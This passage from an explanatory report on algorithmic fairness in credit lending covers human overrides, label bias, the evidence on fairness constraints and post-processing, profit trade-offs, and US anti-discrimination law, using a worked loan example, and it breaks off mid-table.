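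Studies of American judges suggest that the same information can affect decisions differently depending on whom it describes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where a risk score came with a recommended default. Judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate risk scores than for similar white defendants. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues, in which judges read a hypothetical case. Adding a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a relatively poor defendant and less likely to imprison a relatively affluent one. Loan officers have different training and incentives, so they may respond differently.

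Staff can also follow a biased recommendation too readily. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to screen job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The decisions were simulated, so recruiters who have to work with the people they hire might be more careful. Still, this experiment and the health study, in which doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, give firms a reason not to rely on human review to correct bias.

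Discretion can still be useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which store managers improved on an automated ordering system by using information it lacked, and people priced unusual or complex orders better than a model did. A loan officer may likewise know that an applicant has just started a better job. Banning overrides would discard this information, so the lender needs to find out which overrides help.

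How the lender presents the correction may matter too. If an officer sees a score of 0.60 next to a recommendation to approve, the recommendation may look like a mistake. Showing only the recommendation avoids this but gives the officer less information for spotting real errors. The lender could instead explain the policy and ask officers to override only for reasons that the score does not already reflect.

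### Monitoring after launch

To monitor staff and model together, as De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend, the lender should record for each application the score, the recommendation, the final decision, the officer's reason for any override and, where the law permits, the applicant's group. It can then compare override rates between groups for applicants with similar scores. Comparing all applicants could mislead, because officers may override borderline cases more often and one group may have more of them.

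Differences in override rates take longer to detect when there are few cases. The formula given earlier for the smallest detectable gap also applies roughly to override rates. With 140 recommended approvals in group B and a typical override rate of 10%, the lender can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. That is enough to detect the 15-point gap in the example, but detecting a 5-point gap would require about four times as many cases. Comparing individual officers would take much longer.

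A difference in override rates does not prove that officers are prejudiced, because they may have relevant information. The lender can partly check for prejudice by tracking repayment among people whom officers approved but the model would have refused. If these loans perform much better in group B than in group A, officers may be demanding stronger evidence from group B before making an exception. But a few very safe borrowers could also raise group B's average, even if officers applied the same standard to both groups. When officers refuse people the model would approve, the lender learns nothing about repayment. It could have a second officer review a random sample of these refusals without seeing the first decision, which would show whether the refusals were consistent, though not whether they were correct.

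The lender also needs to recheck its thresholds, because they equalize rates only for the population on which it set them. If an employer closes in an area where many group B applicants live, the group's repayment rates may fall at every score, and the old threshold will then admit more defaulters. Within days, the lender can see from selection rates and scores whether the mix of applicants has changed. It can measure a change in repayment rates at a given score only after loans are repaid or default, which can take years, so early missed payments are a useful warning, though an imperfect proxy for default.

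## Testing the remedies when the recorded outcomes are wrong

Most checks on a corrected model compare its decisions with recorded outcomes, so they are only as reliable as those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore warn that fairness constraints and post-processing may mislead a firm whose recorded outcomes are biased.

Suppose the lender's files are accurate for group A, but 20 of the 80 people listed as defaulters in group B actually repaid. The model at first approves none of these 20, but approves 5 after the lender lowers group B's threshold.

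| Group B after the lender lowers the threshold | According to the files | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers | 120 | 140 |
| Good payers approved | 105 | 110 |
| True positive rate | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| Defaulters | 80 | 60 |
| Defaulters approved | 35 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 43.75% | 50% |

An audit based on the files shows a true positive rate of 87.5% in both groups, so the lender believes it has closed the gap when almost 9 points remain. The lower threshold did raise group B's real rate, which was 53.6% before (75 of 140), but the lender now has no reason to look further. The loss on the new loans is also smaller than the files indicate. Of the 50 new borrowers, 35 actually repay, not the 30 recorded, so the loans lose 2,500 rather than 5,000.

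### Where the errors fall

The audit is misleading because the errors in the files mostly affect people with low scores. The model approves 105 of the 120 good payers whom the files list correctly, but only 5 of the 20 good payers whom the files wrongly list as defaulters. This could happen if late payments both lowered people's scores and led staff to write off loans that borrowers later repaid.

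If staff had mislabelled good payers at random, the model would have approved 17 or 18 of the 20, and group B's real rate would have been about 87.5%, as recorded. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove more generally that the recorded true positive rate is still correct as long as chance alone determines which of a group's good payers go missing from the data or get the wrong label.

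Random errors do distort the false positive rate, because mislabelled good payers count as defaulters. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds on the true outcomes, approving 87.5% of good payers and 25% of defaulters in both groups. In group B it approves 15 of the 60 real defaulters and about 17.5 of the 20 mislabelled good payers. The false positive rate calculated from group B's files would be about 41% (32.5 of 80) instead of 25%, so a lender that enforced equalized odds on these files would reject a model that already met the requirement.

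### A constraint that can undo the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain kinds of bias, training on the biased data with a constraint of equal true positive rates recovers the best model, the one that correct data would have produced. The firm does not need to know how large the bias is.

An example shows how the proof works. There are 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, and both kinds of mistake count equally. The best rule approves half of each group. Of the people it approves, 80% repay, and of those it refuses, 20% would have repaid. Now suppose the files list a random half of group B's good payers as defaulters. Of the 100 people the best rule approves in group B, 80 repay, but the files show 40 repaid loans and 60 defaults. According to the files, approving all 100 makes 60 mistakes and refusing them makes 40, so ordinary training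 produces a model that refuses everyone in group B.

A model that approves nobody in group B has a true positive rate of zero there, so under the constraint it must also refuse every good payer in group A. The best rule approves 400 people in group A, of whom 320 repay, so refusing them all adds a net 240 mistakes. Refusing the 100 people in group B avoids only 20. Blum and Stangl show that compromises between the two rules do no better, so the constrained model is the best rule, even though half the labels of group B's good payers are wrong.

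Let *r* be group B's share of the population, *η* the best rule's error rate and *ν* the share of group B's good payers with the wrong label. If nobody is missing from the data, the comparison becomes

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*((1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*) > 0

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.2), or 0.44. A second condition ensures that approving everyone does not give the lowest error on the recorded outcomes either. If the groups' sizes were reversed, the left-hand side would be −0.04, and the constrained model would refuse everyone. The method therefore depends on a large group with reliable records. Blum and Stangl calculate that it works however strong these biases are if group B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

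They also analyse other remedies, and find that some work only against certain biases:

| Remedy | Good payers missing from the data | Good payers listed as defaulters | Both biases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule |
| Equalized odds | Recovers the best rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Can fail |

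The two constraints succeed only under conditions like the one above. Reweighting works in the example because 25% of group B's applicants (50 of 200) are recorded as good payers, compared with 50% in group A. Tripling the weight of those 50 makes the shares equal. Among the group B applicants whom the best rule approves, the 40 recorded good payers then count as 120 and outweigh the 60 recorded defaulters.

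Reweighting fails when two biases cancel out in the recorded repayment rate. Suppose a quarter of each group would repay, so group B's 400 applicants consist of 100 good payers and 300 defaulters. If two-thirds of the defaulters are missing from the data and half of the good payers are recorded as defaulters, the data show 50 good payers among 200 people. That is a quarter, as in group A, so the formula makes no correction, even though half of group B's good payers have the wrong label.

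Blum and Stangl reject statistical parity altogether, which is too sweeping because their counterexample concerns people missing from the data. If half of each group would repay, a perfect rule approves half of each group. If half of group B's good payers are then missing from the data, the same rule approves only a third of the group B applicants who remain, which violates statistical parity. Wrong labels alone do not change how many people a rule approves. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a statistical parity constraint would also force a model that refused all of group B to refuse all of group A, and it would recover the best rule for the same reason. Sharma and Deshpande derive general conditions for this recovery, and the example satisfies them.

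### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem assumes that both groups have the same base rate, that the best rule is equally accurate in both, that errors in the labels are random, and that data are unlimited. At least two of these assumptions fail for the lender in the first table, because 80% of group A and 70% of group B would actually repay, and the label errors occur among people with low scores. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equal base rates by pointing to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which the police arrest one group far more often. To defend it for loans, a lender would need comparable evidence from outside its own files.

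Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the assumptions by allowing the best rule to be more reliable for some applicants than for others, within a limit. They also extend the result to any pattern of repayment if the model can decline to decide uncertain cases, which a lender could pass to a loan officer. The recovered decisions are then right for everyone except the applicants in those uncertain cases. For models of a restricted type, they require the best model to remain the best if the data changes slightly. All these versions still assume that the best model on correct data has equal true positive rates across groups, so they don't help a firm whose groups really differ in this respect.

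Bias that returns every time a firm collects data is harder to undo. If some of group B's records disappear in each round and staff mislabel some of the remaining good payers, the firm eventually has little evidence about the group. Sharma and Deshpande conclude that recovery then fails in the long run. They acknowledge that their simple models cannot faithfully represent biases that build up through complex social interactions.

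### Students with two sets of labels

Testing the theory on real people requires both biased and correct labels for the same cases, and few datasets have them. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life Performance of Fairness Interventions*, created such a dataset from records of 856 secondary school students, which included their sex, study time and alcohol consumption. They primed participants to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict from these records which students would pass. Researchers can train a model on the biased predictions and score it on the students' actual results.

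In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten fairness methods this way. Four changed the training data, for example by altering labels or sampling some groups more heavily. Five changed the training procedure, using techniques that included the reductions method, an adversary and several penalties. The tenth set a separate threshold for each group after training. The researchers ran each method at several strengths and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

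Defrance and colleagues found that fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the actual results. Methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels also tended to do worse on the actual results. This makes sense, because a model can score well on biased labels by copying the prejudice of the people who supplied them. Defrance and colleagues note that Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, found a similar pattern on synthetic data. So a loss of accuracy measured on biased labels is poor evidence that a fairness remedy has made decisions worse.

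This is the best evidence against a general warning about constraints, because the methods helped despite learning from biased labels. But the dataset is small, and its creators deliberately provoked the bias. The actual exam results may also contain some bias.

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, used the same students to test a method that models the errors in the labels. The analyst specifies how likely each kind of error is in each group. During training, the software applies these error rates to the model's predictions and compares the result with the biased labels. For example, the lender's files mislabel one in seven of group B's good payers (20 of 140). If the model estimates that 70% of group B would repay, the software multiplies this by 6/7 to get 60%, which matches the repayment rate in the files. After training, the lender removes the error rates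 and uses the model's estimate of 70%.

When scored against the students' actual results, this method had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) than three simpler remedies: leaving out the students' sex, changing some labels before training, and setting group thresholds for statistical parity. When scored against the biased labels, the three simpler remedies appeared to perform better, so a school that had only those labels would have picked the wrong method.

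Adriaensen and colleagues gave the new method an advantage in the comparison by estimating the error rates from the actual results, which the other remedies did not use. A firm would have to verify some of its labels to estimate these rates. By their formula, estimating an error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence requires 184 verified good payers from the affected group, more than the 140 in group B. That figure covers the worst case. If the true rate is about 14%, the usual approximation gives about 50, but an error of 10 points would be large relative to that rate.

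### Planting one bias at a time

The school data contain one main bias, and nobody controlled exactly which students it affected. In a simulation, researchers can choose the bias and compare the results with the truth. For example, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulate loan applications from two groups, with adjustable biases, in *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*.

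*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes such experiments, conducted with researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In one pair of experiments, women's recorded repayment rate is lower than men's, but for different reasons. With *historical bias*, the difference is real and results from past injustice, such as lower incomes. With *measurement bias*, women are just as creditworthy, but bank clerks give men more time to repay, so more men are recorded as having repaid. The two biases produce very similar patterns in the data. A second pair of experiments makes the same distinction for test scores in university admissions.

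| Planted bias | Leaving out the protected attribute | Thresholds for statistical parity | Thresholds for equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in repayment | Equalizes approval rates | Equalize approval rates but reduce accuracy | Equalize the rates at little cost in accuracy |
| Distorted record of repayment | Removes the disparity | Remove the disparity | Leave a real gap that the records hide |
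| Real difference in test scores | Has no effect | Equalize admission rates but reduce accuracy | Equalize the rates at little cost in accuracy |
| Distorted test scores | Creates a disparity and reduces accuracy | Have little to correct | Have little to correct |

Deleting group membership from the data has no effect when the test scores reveal it anyway, and does harm when the scores are distorted, as the grades of first-generation graduates are. A firm that chose deletion based only on the recorded gap could get any of these results.

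Equal true positive rates recover the best rule in Blum and Stangl's theorem but leave a hidden gap in Baumann's second row, because the wrong labels fall on different people. In the theorem, good payers are mislabelled at random. In the simulation, the distortion lowers every woman's underlying repayment score by about the same amount, so the mislabelled women are those who only just qualify as good payers. The model also tends to give these women lower scores, like the 20 mislabelled good payers in group B, so the recorded true positive rate overstates the share of good payers it approves.

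Statistical parity succeeds in the second row partly because Baumann's simulation made men and women equally creditworthy, so equal approval rates were close to correct. Leaving out sex worked because it could not be inferred from the other variables, but in a real lender's data it usually can be. Baumann also notes that group thresholds would work less well if the errors depended on other characteristics.

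Adriaensen and colleagues addressed the first of these limits in simulations of 10,000 people. The standard remedies pushed the gap between groups towards zero even when the groups really differed. The method that modelled the label errors removed the planted bias and kept the real difference, if the analyst knew the error rate. They planted an error rate of 30% and varied the rate that the analyst assumed. Accuracy was highest when the assumed rate was correct, but small mistakes did little harm. They did not test what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong pattern of errors. If the lender assumed that one in seven good payers had the wrong label regardless of their score, it would correct too little among people with low scores, where most of the errors are.

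### Evidence from images

Wrong labels can also give false reassurance in tasks far from lending. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline an object in a picture. In a set of 30,000 photographs of faces, they kept the original outlines for men, which served as labels, and shrank the outlines for some of the women. They then compared how closely the model's outlines overlapped with the labels for each sex. When they raised the share of women's labels that were distorted from 50% to 75%, the gap between the sexes shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points measured against the distorted labels, but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points measured against the original ones.

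Penalties for group differences reduced the gap on cells and skin lesions, but not on faces. With half of the women's labels distorted, the true gap on the faces was 5.5 points without a penalty, 5.6 with one for statistical parity and 5.7 with one for equalized odds. On microscope images of cells, the same penalties reduced the gap from 4.4 points to 3.4 and 3.6. On pictures of skin lesions, where the model did worse on darker skin, they reduced it from 19.6 to 13.6 and 13.9. But average overlap in the lesion pictures also fell by about 2 points, so part of that reduction must have come from worse results for lighter skin.

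Parikh and colleagues did better by training the model to recognise each group's style of labelling and then apply the more reliable group's style to everyone. This cut the gap to 0.5 points on the faces and 6.7 on the skin lesions. Like Blum and Stangl's constraint, the method needs a group with trustworthy labels. Outlines also differ from loan outcomes because their errors cluster along the edge of an object, so a lender can infer little about its own likely gains from the size of these improvements.

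### How far the recommended remedies hold up

The warning about label bias in De-Arteaga and colleagues' table is best supported as a warning about measurement. In the school data, the simulations and the face pictures, judging a remedy by biased labels gave misleading results about its performance. Li and colleagues' experiments on buying more biased labels showed the same problem, and the health algorithm looked nearly unbiased when auditors compared its scores with cost.

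The warning is a weaker argument against using constraints and post-processing, because they can improve decisions despite biased labels, and in the school data they often did. A firm that cannot get better labels for another two years may reasonably use these methods until then, but it should not treat equal recorded rates as proof that they worked. Statistical parity does not use the labels, so errors in them do not affect it, but it also cannot distinguish a real difference in repayment from one created by those errors.

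Blum and Stangl's results also support the table's advice that constraints may help with sampling bias, at least when chance determines which good payers are missing. The simulation with distorted test scores supports letting a model treat groups differently when a variable means different things for them. None of this work tests the table's advice about staff who use the model unevenly or about tasks with unsound assumptions.

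Checking group B's recorded defaults against bank records would show the lender how many labels are wrong and which borrowers are mislabelled. The model approves 25% of the mislabelled good payers and 87.5% of the correctly labelled ones. With a difference that large, the errors are very unlikely to be random, so the lender should correct the labels before it sets group B's threshold. If the two shares were similar, the lender could trust the recorded true positive rate more, but not the recorded false positive rate.

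## Accuracy and profit under the different remedies

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that claims of an inherent trade-off between fairness and utility (the firm's business goals, such as profit) rest on four assumptions, which real projects often violate. Many managers expect a fairer model to be less profitable. The argument is that if a lender already uses the most profitable model available, a fairness rule can only leave that model in place or force the lender to choose a less profitable one.

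### The assumptions behind the trade-off

The first assumption is that the utility function is strictly convex. If the function is a cost that the firm wants to minimise, this means it has a single lowest point, so only one model is best. If several models instead earn the same profit, the lender can switch to the fairest one without losing profit.

The second assumption is that there is no sampling bias. Suppose one model has error rates of 10% in group A and 30% in group B, and a fairer model has rates of 12% and 20%. In a sample where only 5% of people belong to group B, the first model has the lower average error, 11% against 12.4%. Among the lender's actual applicants, 20% of whom belong to group B, the fairer model has the lower error, 13.6% against 14%. A lender relying on the sample would therefore conclude that the fairer model reduces accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, when it would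 raise accuracy among applicants by 0.4 points.

Third, the model must optimise what the business actually wants, and the firm must measure it without error. A hospital that wants to find its sickest patients does so better when it stops underestimating Black patients' needs.

Today's decisions can affect future profit, contrary to the fourth assumption. People who expect a refusal have less reason to improve their finances, and a reputation for unfairness can drive customers away.

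De-Arteaga and colleagues do not match these assumptions to their six sources of bias one by one, but their discussion suggests the following:

| Source of bias | Assumption it breaks | Consequence for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | No sampling bias; also no feedback, if past refusals caused it | The best model on file may not be the best for real applicants. |
| Label bias | Correct objective, measured without error | The recorded cost of fairness may be wrong. |
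| Assumptions built into the task | Correct objective, measured without error | Higher accuracy may have no business value. |
| Differential subgroup validity | None | The trade-off is real until the lender gets better variables. |
| An objective that serves the average | None | The trade-off is real as long as the model has to stay simple. |
| Uneven use by staff | Correct objective, measured without error | Profit depends on final decisions, which the model does not control. |

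Fairness can still reduce accuracy or profit when an assumption fails, but the optimisation argument no longer proves that it must. In other cases, the loss is clearly real. De-Arteaga and colleagues borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman between injustices that make predictions inaccurate and injustices that predictions accurately reflect. Staples, for example, may have correctly estimated what poorer customers would pay, in which case treating them more fairly would have meant giving up some of that revenue.

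### Seventeen remedies on the same data

Researchers have mostly measured the trade-off by running many remedies on the same public datasets. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 remedies on eight tasks from five datasets, using 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness. Some of the 17 are versions of the same method, so the study covers 12 distinct methods.

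The remedies significantly reduced performance in 53% of cases and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. In 25% of cases they made both worse. Even the most successful remedy beat the others in only 30% of cases. The share of cases with better fairness ranged from 24% to 59% across the four fairness measures.

These percentages measure how often a change was statistically significant, so a small loss of accuracy counts as much as a large one. They also don't show why one remedy beats another, which might be because it started from a better model or because it left more of the gap in place.

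### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that two problems in earlier comparisons made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers typically required post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group, to produce exactly equal error rates, but allowed other methods to leave a gap. They also compared methods that used models of different quality.

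Suppose that training under a constraint gives the lender 84% accuracy with a 5-point gap, while group thresholds on its current model give 82% with no gap. The constrained model may have better scores, or it may be more accurate only because it closes less of the gap. Cruz and Hardt separate the two explanations as follows:

1. They take the scores of every trained model, including those trained for fairness, and find the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This is *unprocessing*, roughly the reverse of post-processing, and it measures how good the underlying scores are.
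2. They keep the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy.
3. For that model, they find the most accurate group thresholds that keep the gap within a limit *r*, and repeat this for limits from zero upwards in steps of one percentage point.
4. On new data, they compare the results with every other model at the same size of gap.

The limit applies to both error rates and to every pair of groups *a* and *b*:

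|TPR*ₐ* − TPR*_b*| ≤ *r* and |FPR*ₐ* − FPR*_b*| ≤ *r*

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Allowing a small gap between groups in these rates can preserve a lot of accuracy. Exact equality may require a lottery like the one that cost the example lender 12,000, but in an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a 5-point gap made a lottery unnecessary.

In one study, researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets with 49,000 to 2.3 million records. They used 16 combinations of a learning method and a fairness remedy, plus four learning methods with no remedy. In every test, setting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat all the alternatives, within the margin of error.

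The training methods were still useful, because on three of the five main datasets the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness remedy. This may be because these methods use more computing power. The reductions method, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version. A lender could include such models among its candidates, choose the one with the most accurate scores, and then set the thresholds.

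The evidence covers only equalized odds and tabular data, and it rests on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct. The datasets were also large, and a lender with only 200 records from group B could not set that group's threshold nearly as precisely.

### One group's gain and another's loss

Overall accuracy does not show which group loses under a remedy. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight remedies on 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model. The 32 tasks with a single protected attribute give 256 pairings of remedy and task. The worse-off group's selection rate rose significantly in 164 of these and fell in 8. The better-off group's rate fell in 133 and rose in 19. The table gives averages for three familiar remedies.

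| | Selection rate, better-off group | Selection rate, worse-off group | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
| Reweighting | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

Reweighting overcorrected slightly, so the group that was originally better off ended up with the lower average true positive rate. In all three cases, good candidates in that group were left worse off.

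Chen, Li and colleagues overstate this pattern by calling it zero-sum, because the gains and losses do not always cancel out. The most advanced remedy they tested, MirrorFair, raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 percentage points. It trains a second model on data with the protected attribute switched and combines the two models' predictions. Unless the number of favourable decisions is fixed, one group can gain without another losing.

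The researchers confirmed this by applying MirrorFair only to the worse-off group and leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. Compared with applying it to everyone, accuracy was about the same in 28 of 32 tasks. The gap in selection rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks, because the better-off group no longer lost anything. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3. For the lender, the extra point would mean ten more loans per 1,000 applicants. If 60% of those borrowers repaid, the lender would lose 1,000 on the loans, or 2.4% of its original profit.

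### Language models and conventional methods

Some researchers now replace the conventional model with a large language model, which predicts each person's outcome from a written description of them. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional remedies with eight that change the prompt, on six tasks from three datasets. The prompt-based remedies gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 16 examples with known outcomes and changed which examples it received or how they were labelled.

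The conventional remedies were 11.1% more accurate on average, and their gaps were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the measure. GPT-4o-mini did especially badly on the COMPAS data when it was given no examples. Its rates of favourable predictions for the two racial groups differed by 61 percentage points, compared with 29 for conventional models with no remedy.

On census data, the researchers repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and three other stronger models, and the conventional methods were significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. More capable models released since then may do better, but 16 examples contain far less information than the full training data that the conventional methods used. When the researchers *fine-tuned* two small language models (trained them further on all the records), the models' performance became competitive. But the fine-tuned models were never significantly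 fairer than the conventional ones, and training each one took an average of 1.1 hours and cost an average of $8.32.

A small gap in selection rates can be misleading, as one fine-tuned model shows. Before training GPT-4o-mini on the census data, the researchers removed the parts of each variable that were associated with sex. The gap in selection rates fell from 16.8 percentage points to 1.7, but accuracy also fell, from 87.1% to 78.7%. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be roughly 75% accurate. The published figures imply that the model identified only about 15% of high earners, down from about 64%. The gap in true positive rates grew slightly, from 5.5 points to 6.9.

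Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the more encouraging results of earlier language model studies to test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. When they switched from such a test set to one with the natural mix of people, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. A lender should therefore test a model on the mix of people who actually apply.

### What fairness costs in money

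Accuracy and profit can move in opposite directions. With the lower threshold for group B, the lender makes 830 correct decisions out of 1,000 instead of 820, but its profit falls by 12% because defaults are so costly.

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, estimated profit directly. They tested eight remedies on seven credit datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 applicants each, comparing people under 25 with older people. The results are averages relative to a model with no remedy, and a negative number in the last column means the gap grew.

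| Remedy | Change in profit | Reduction in error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −23.0% | 61.2% |
| Changing variables so that they do not reveal age | −10.6% | 4.5% |
| Penalty for dependence on age | −4.3% | 9.4% |
| Adversarial training | −13.9% | 3.0% |
| Constraint on a chosen fairness measure | −7.3% | −20.9% |
| Reject-option classification | −30.7% | 74.6% |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | −59.7% | −11.1% |
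| Platt scaling for each group | −27.0% | −108.5% |

The average loss of profit was 22%, but that includes three remedies that reduced profit and also widened the gap. All eight remedies widened the gap in the share of approved loans that were repaid. The best combinations of remedy and model brought the error-rate gap below 0.2 for an average loss of 4.9% of profit, while closing it completely took more than 35%. These combinations were chosen using results on the test data, so a bank that has to choose in advance should expect to lose more.

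The 4.9% figure may also buy less fairness than it appears to. The gap is defined, in an equivalent form, as

gap = ½ × |(FPR_B − FPR_A) + (TPR_B − TPR_A)|

The formula adds the two differences before taking the absolute value, so a higher false positive rate can cancel out a lower true positive rate. Even without cancellation, 0.2 is a generous limit. The example lender's original gap is ½ × |−6.25 − 25|, or 15.6 points, so the lender already meets the limit even though it turns away three in eight good payers in group B.

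The profit estimates depend on how much a default costs. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann assume that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of the amount lent and that a default loses 27.5% on average. In their model, 55% of defaults cause no loss, 10% lose the full amount, and losses on the rest are spread evenly in between. The example lender's defaults are far costlier, so it would lose much more on each risky approval. The study's profit formula also deducts the interest that each refused good payer would have paid, so a 22% loss on this measure would not appear as a 22% loss in a bank's accounts.

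Post-processing looks much worse in Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann's experiments than in Cruz and Hardt's, partly because the tests differed so much. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann used the version that requires exactly equal error rates, averaged the results over four types of model instead of starting from the best one, and had smaller samples. In their smallest dataset, each sample used to fit the correction contained only about 23 people under 25. A correction based on so few people may not carry over to new applicants, which could explain why the gap grew.

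In *The Cost of Fairness in AI* (2022), Moritz von Zahn, Stefan Feuerriegel and Niklas Kühl studied an online retailer that used visitors' clicks to decide who received a coupon. Fairness remedies reduced predictive performance only slightly but still increased the financial cost, which can happen when the extra mistakes are expensive.

In 2021, Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported that correcting bias caused negligible losses of accuracy in public projects on education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. These programmes could help only a limited number of people, and the researchers adjusted the selection after training the models. When the number of places is fixed, a correction near the cut-off swaps people with similar scores. If a programme moves ten places from people with a 62% chance of needing help to people with a 58% chance, it will reach only 0.4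 fewer people in need, on average. The example lender's lower threshold instead adds loans, most of which are expected to lose money.

### Several remedies in sequence

De-Arteaga and colleagues advise firms to combine remedies because one is often not enough. For example, medical researchers can recruit more diverse patients for new clinical trials, but they cannot repeat every old trial, so they also need statistical corrections for existing data.

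In *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, Ghai (2023) tested nine single remedies and 50 combinations applied at different stages. According to *Cascaded Debiasing*, the 2022 conference paper on the same experiments, combinations were fairer but less accurate than single remedies overall, and adding another remedy did not always help. On the census data, Ghai found several cases in which more remedies left a larger gap in accuracy between groups.

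A second remedy can cancel the first. In the earlier example, a constraint in effect sets the cut-off at 85% for group A and 60% for group B. The model may do this by shifting the scores so that a single 80% cut-off produces these decisions. If an analyst then notices that the scores no longer match repayment rates and recalibrates them for each group, the shift disappears, and the 80% cut-off approves the same people as before the constraint. Unprocessing, which resets each group's threshold to maximise accuracy, can have the same effect.

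Combining remedies can also overcorrect. The rent checks alone closed the gap in true positive rates. If the lender also kept the lower threshold it had introduced before the checks, it would make unprofitable loans to close a gap that no longer existed. It should therefore correct the data first, then train and recalibrate the model, and set the thresholds last, measuring the gap after each step. It should reset the thresholds whenever an earlier step changes.

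### What the benchmarks hold fixed

Nearly all these comparisons take the prediction task and the data as given, so they cover only algorithm modification and post-processing. They also train and test models on data from the same source, treat the recorded outcomes as true, and include only one round of decisions. These are three of the four assumptions behind the trade-off. If a firm's bias violates one of them, a benchmark may overstate how much accuracy or profit the firm would lose by making its model fairer. ABCFair, which could check predictions against students' actual results, found that fairer models were more accurate.

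Some of the datasets are also poor. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because it has measurement errors and some of its variables reveal the outcome. They also avoided German Credit, which has only 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975 and whose coding makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. Both large comparisons by Chen and co-authors nevertheless include tasks on sex in German Credit, and Li, Zhang and colleagues use COMPAS for two of their six tasks.

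The comparisons also omit most of the cost of implementing a remedy. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann note that training methods require a bank to replace its scoring model, while post-processing can be added to the existing one. A bank might reasonably accept a somewhat larger loss on each loan to avoid rebuilding its system. To compare all four choices, the lender would have to run its own small trials. For instance, it could check some defaults against bank records and look at some declined applicants' rent histories before retraining the model or moving a threshold. A benchmark with fixed data could not have identified the rent checks, which were the only remedy in the example that increased the lender's profit.

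## What the law and access to the model allow

The lender sets a lower threshold for group B, so it treats two applicants with the same score differently because of their group. If the groups differ by race or sex, American law will usually forbid this, even if it closes a gap between them. A business may also be unable to use a lawful remedy because another company owns the model.

### Two kinds of discrimination

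*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains that a policy that openly distinguishes between groups counts as disparate treatment even if a firm adopts it with good intentions. The same is true of a policy that uses a *close proxy*, usually understood as a variable that predicts outcomes solely or largely because it correlates with the protected attribute. A small geographic area can be a close proxy for race in a segregated city.

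*Disparate impact* arises when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Courts and regulators assess it in three steps:

1. Does the practice disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, could the firm meet that need with a less discriminatory alternative?

The lender's ratio of selection rates, 0.60, would probably be enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim. The lender could then defend its model by showing that it predicts repayment, unless an alternative predicted repayment about as well with a smaller gap between groups. This defence is generally unavailable against a disparate treatment claim, so a lender that uses group membership to reduce disparate impact can face a claim that is harder to answer.

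### Where each intervention uses the protected attribute

Almost every remedy for bias uses the protected attribute at some stage, if only to measure the gap between groups. The legal risk depends mainly on whether the attribute also affects how the firm treats an individual.

| Intervention | In design | In training | At the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | To compare how each label affects each group | No | No |
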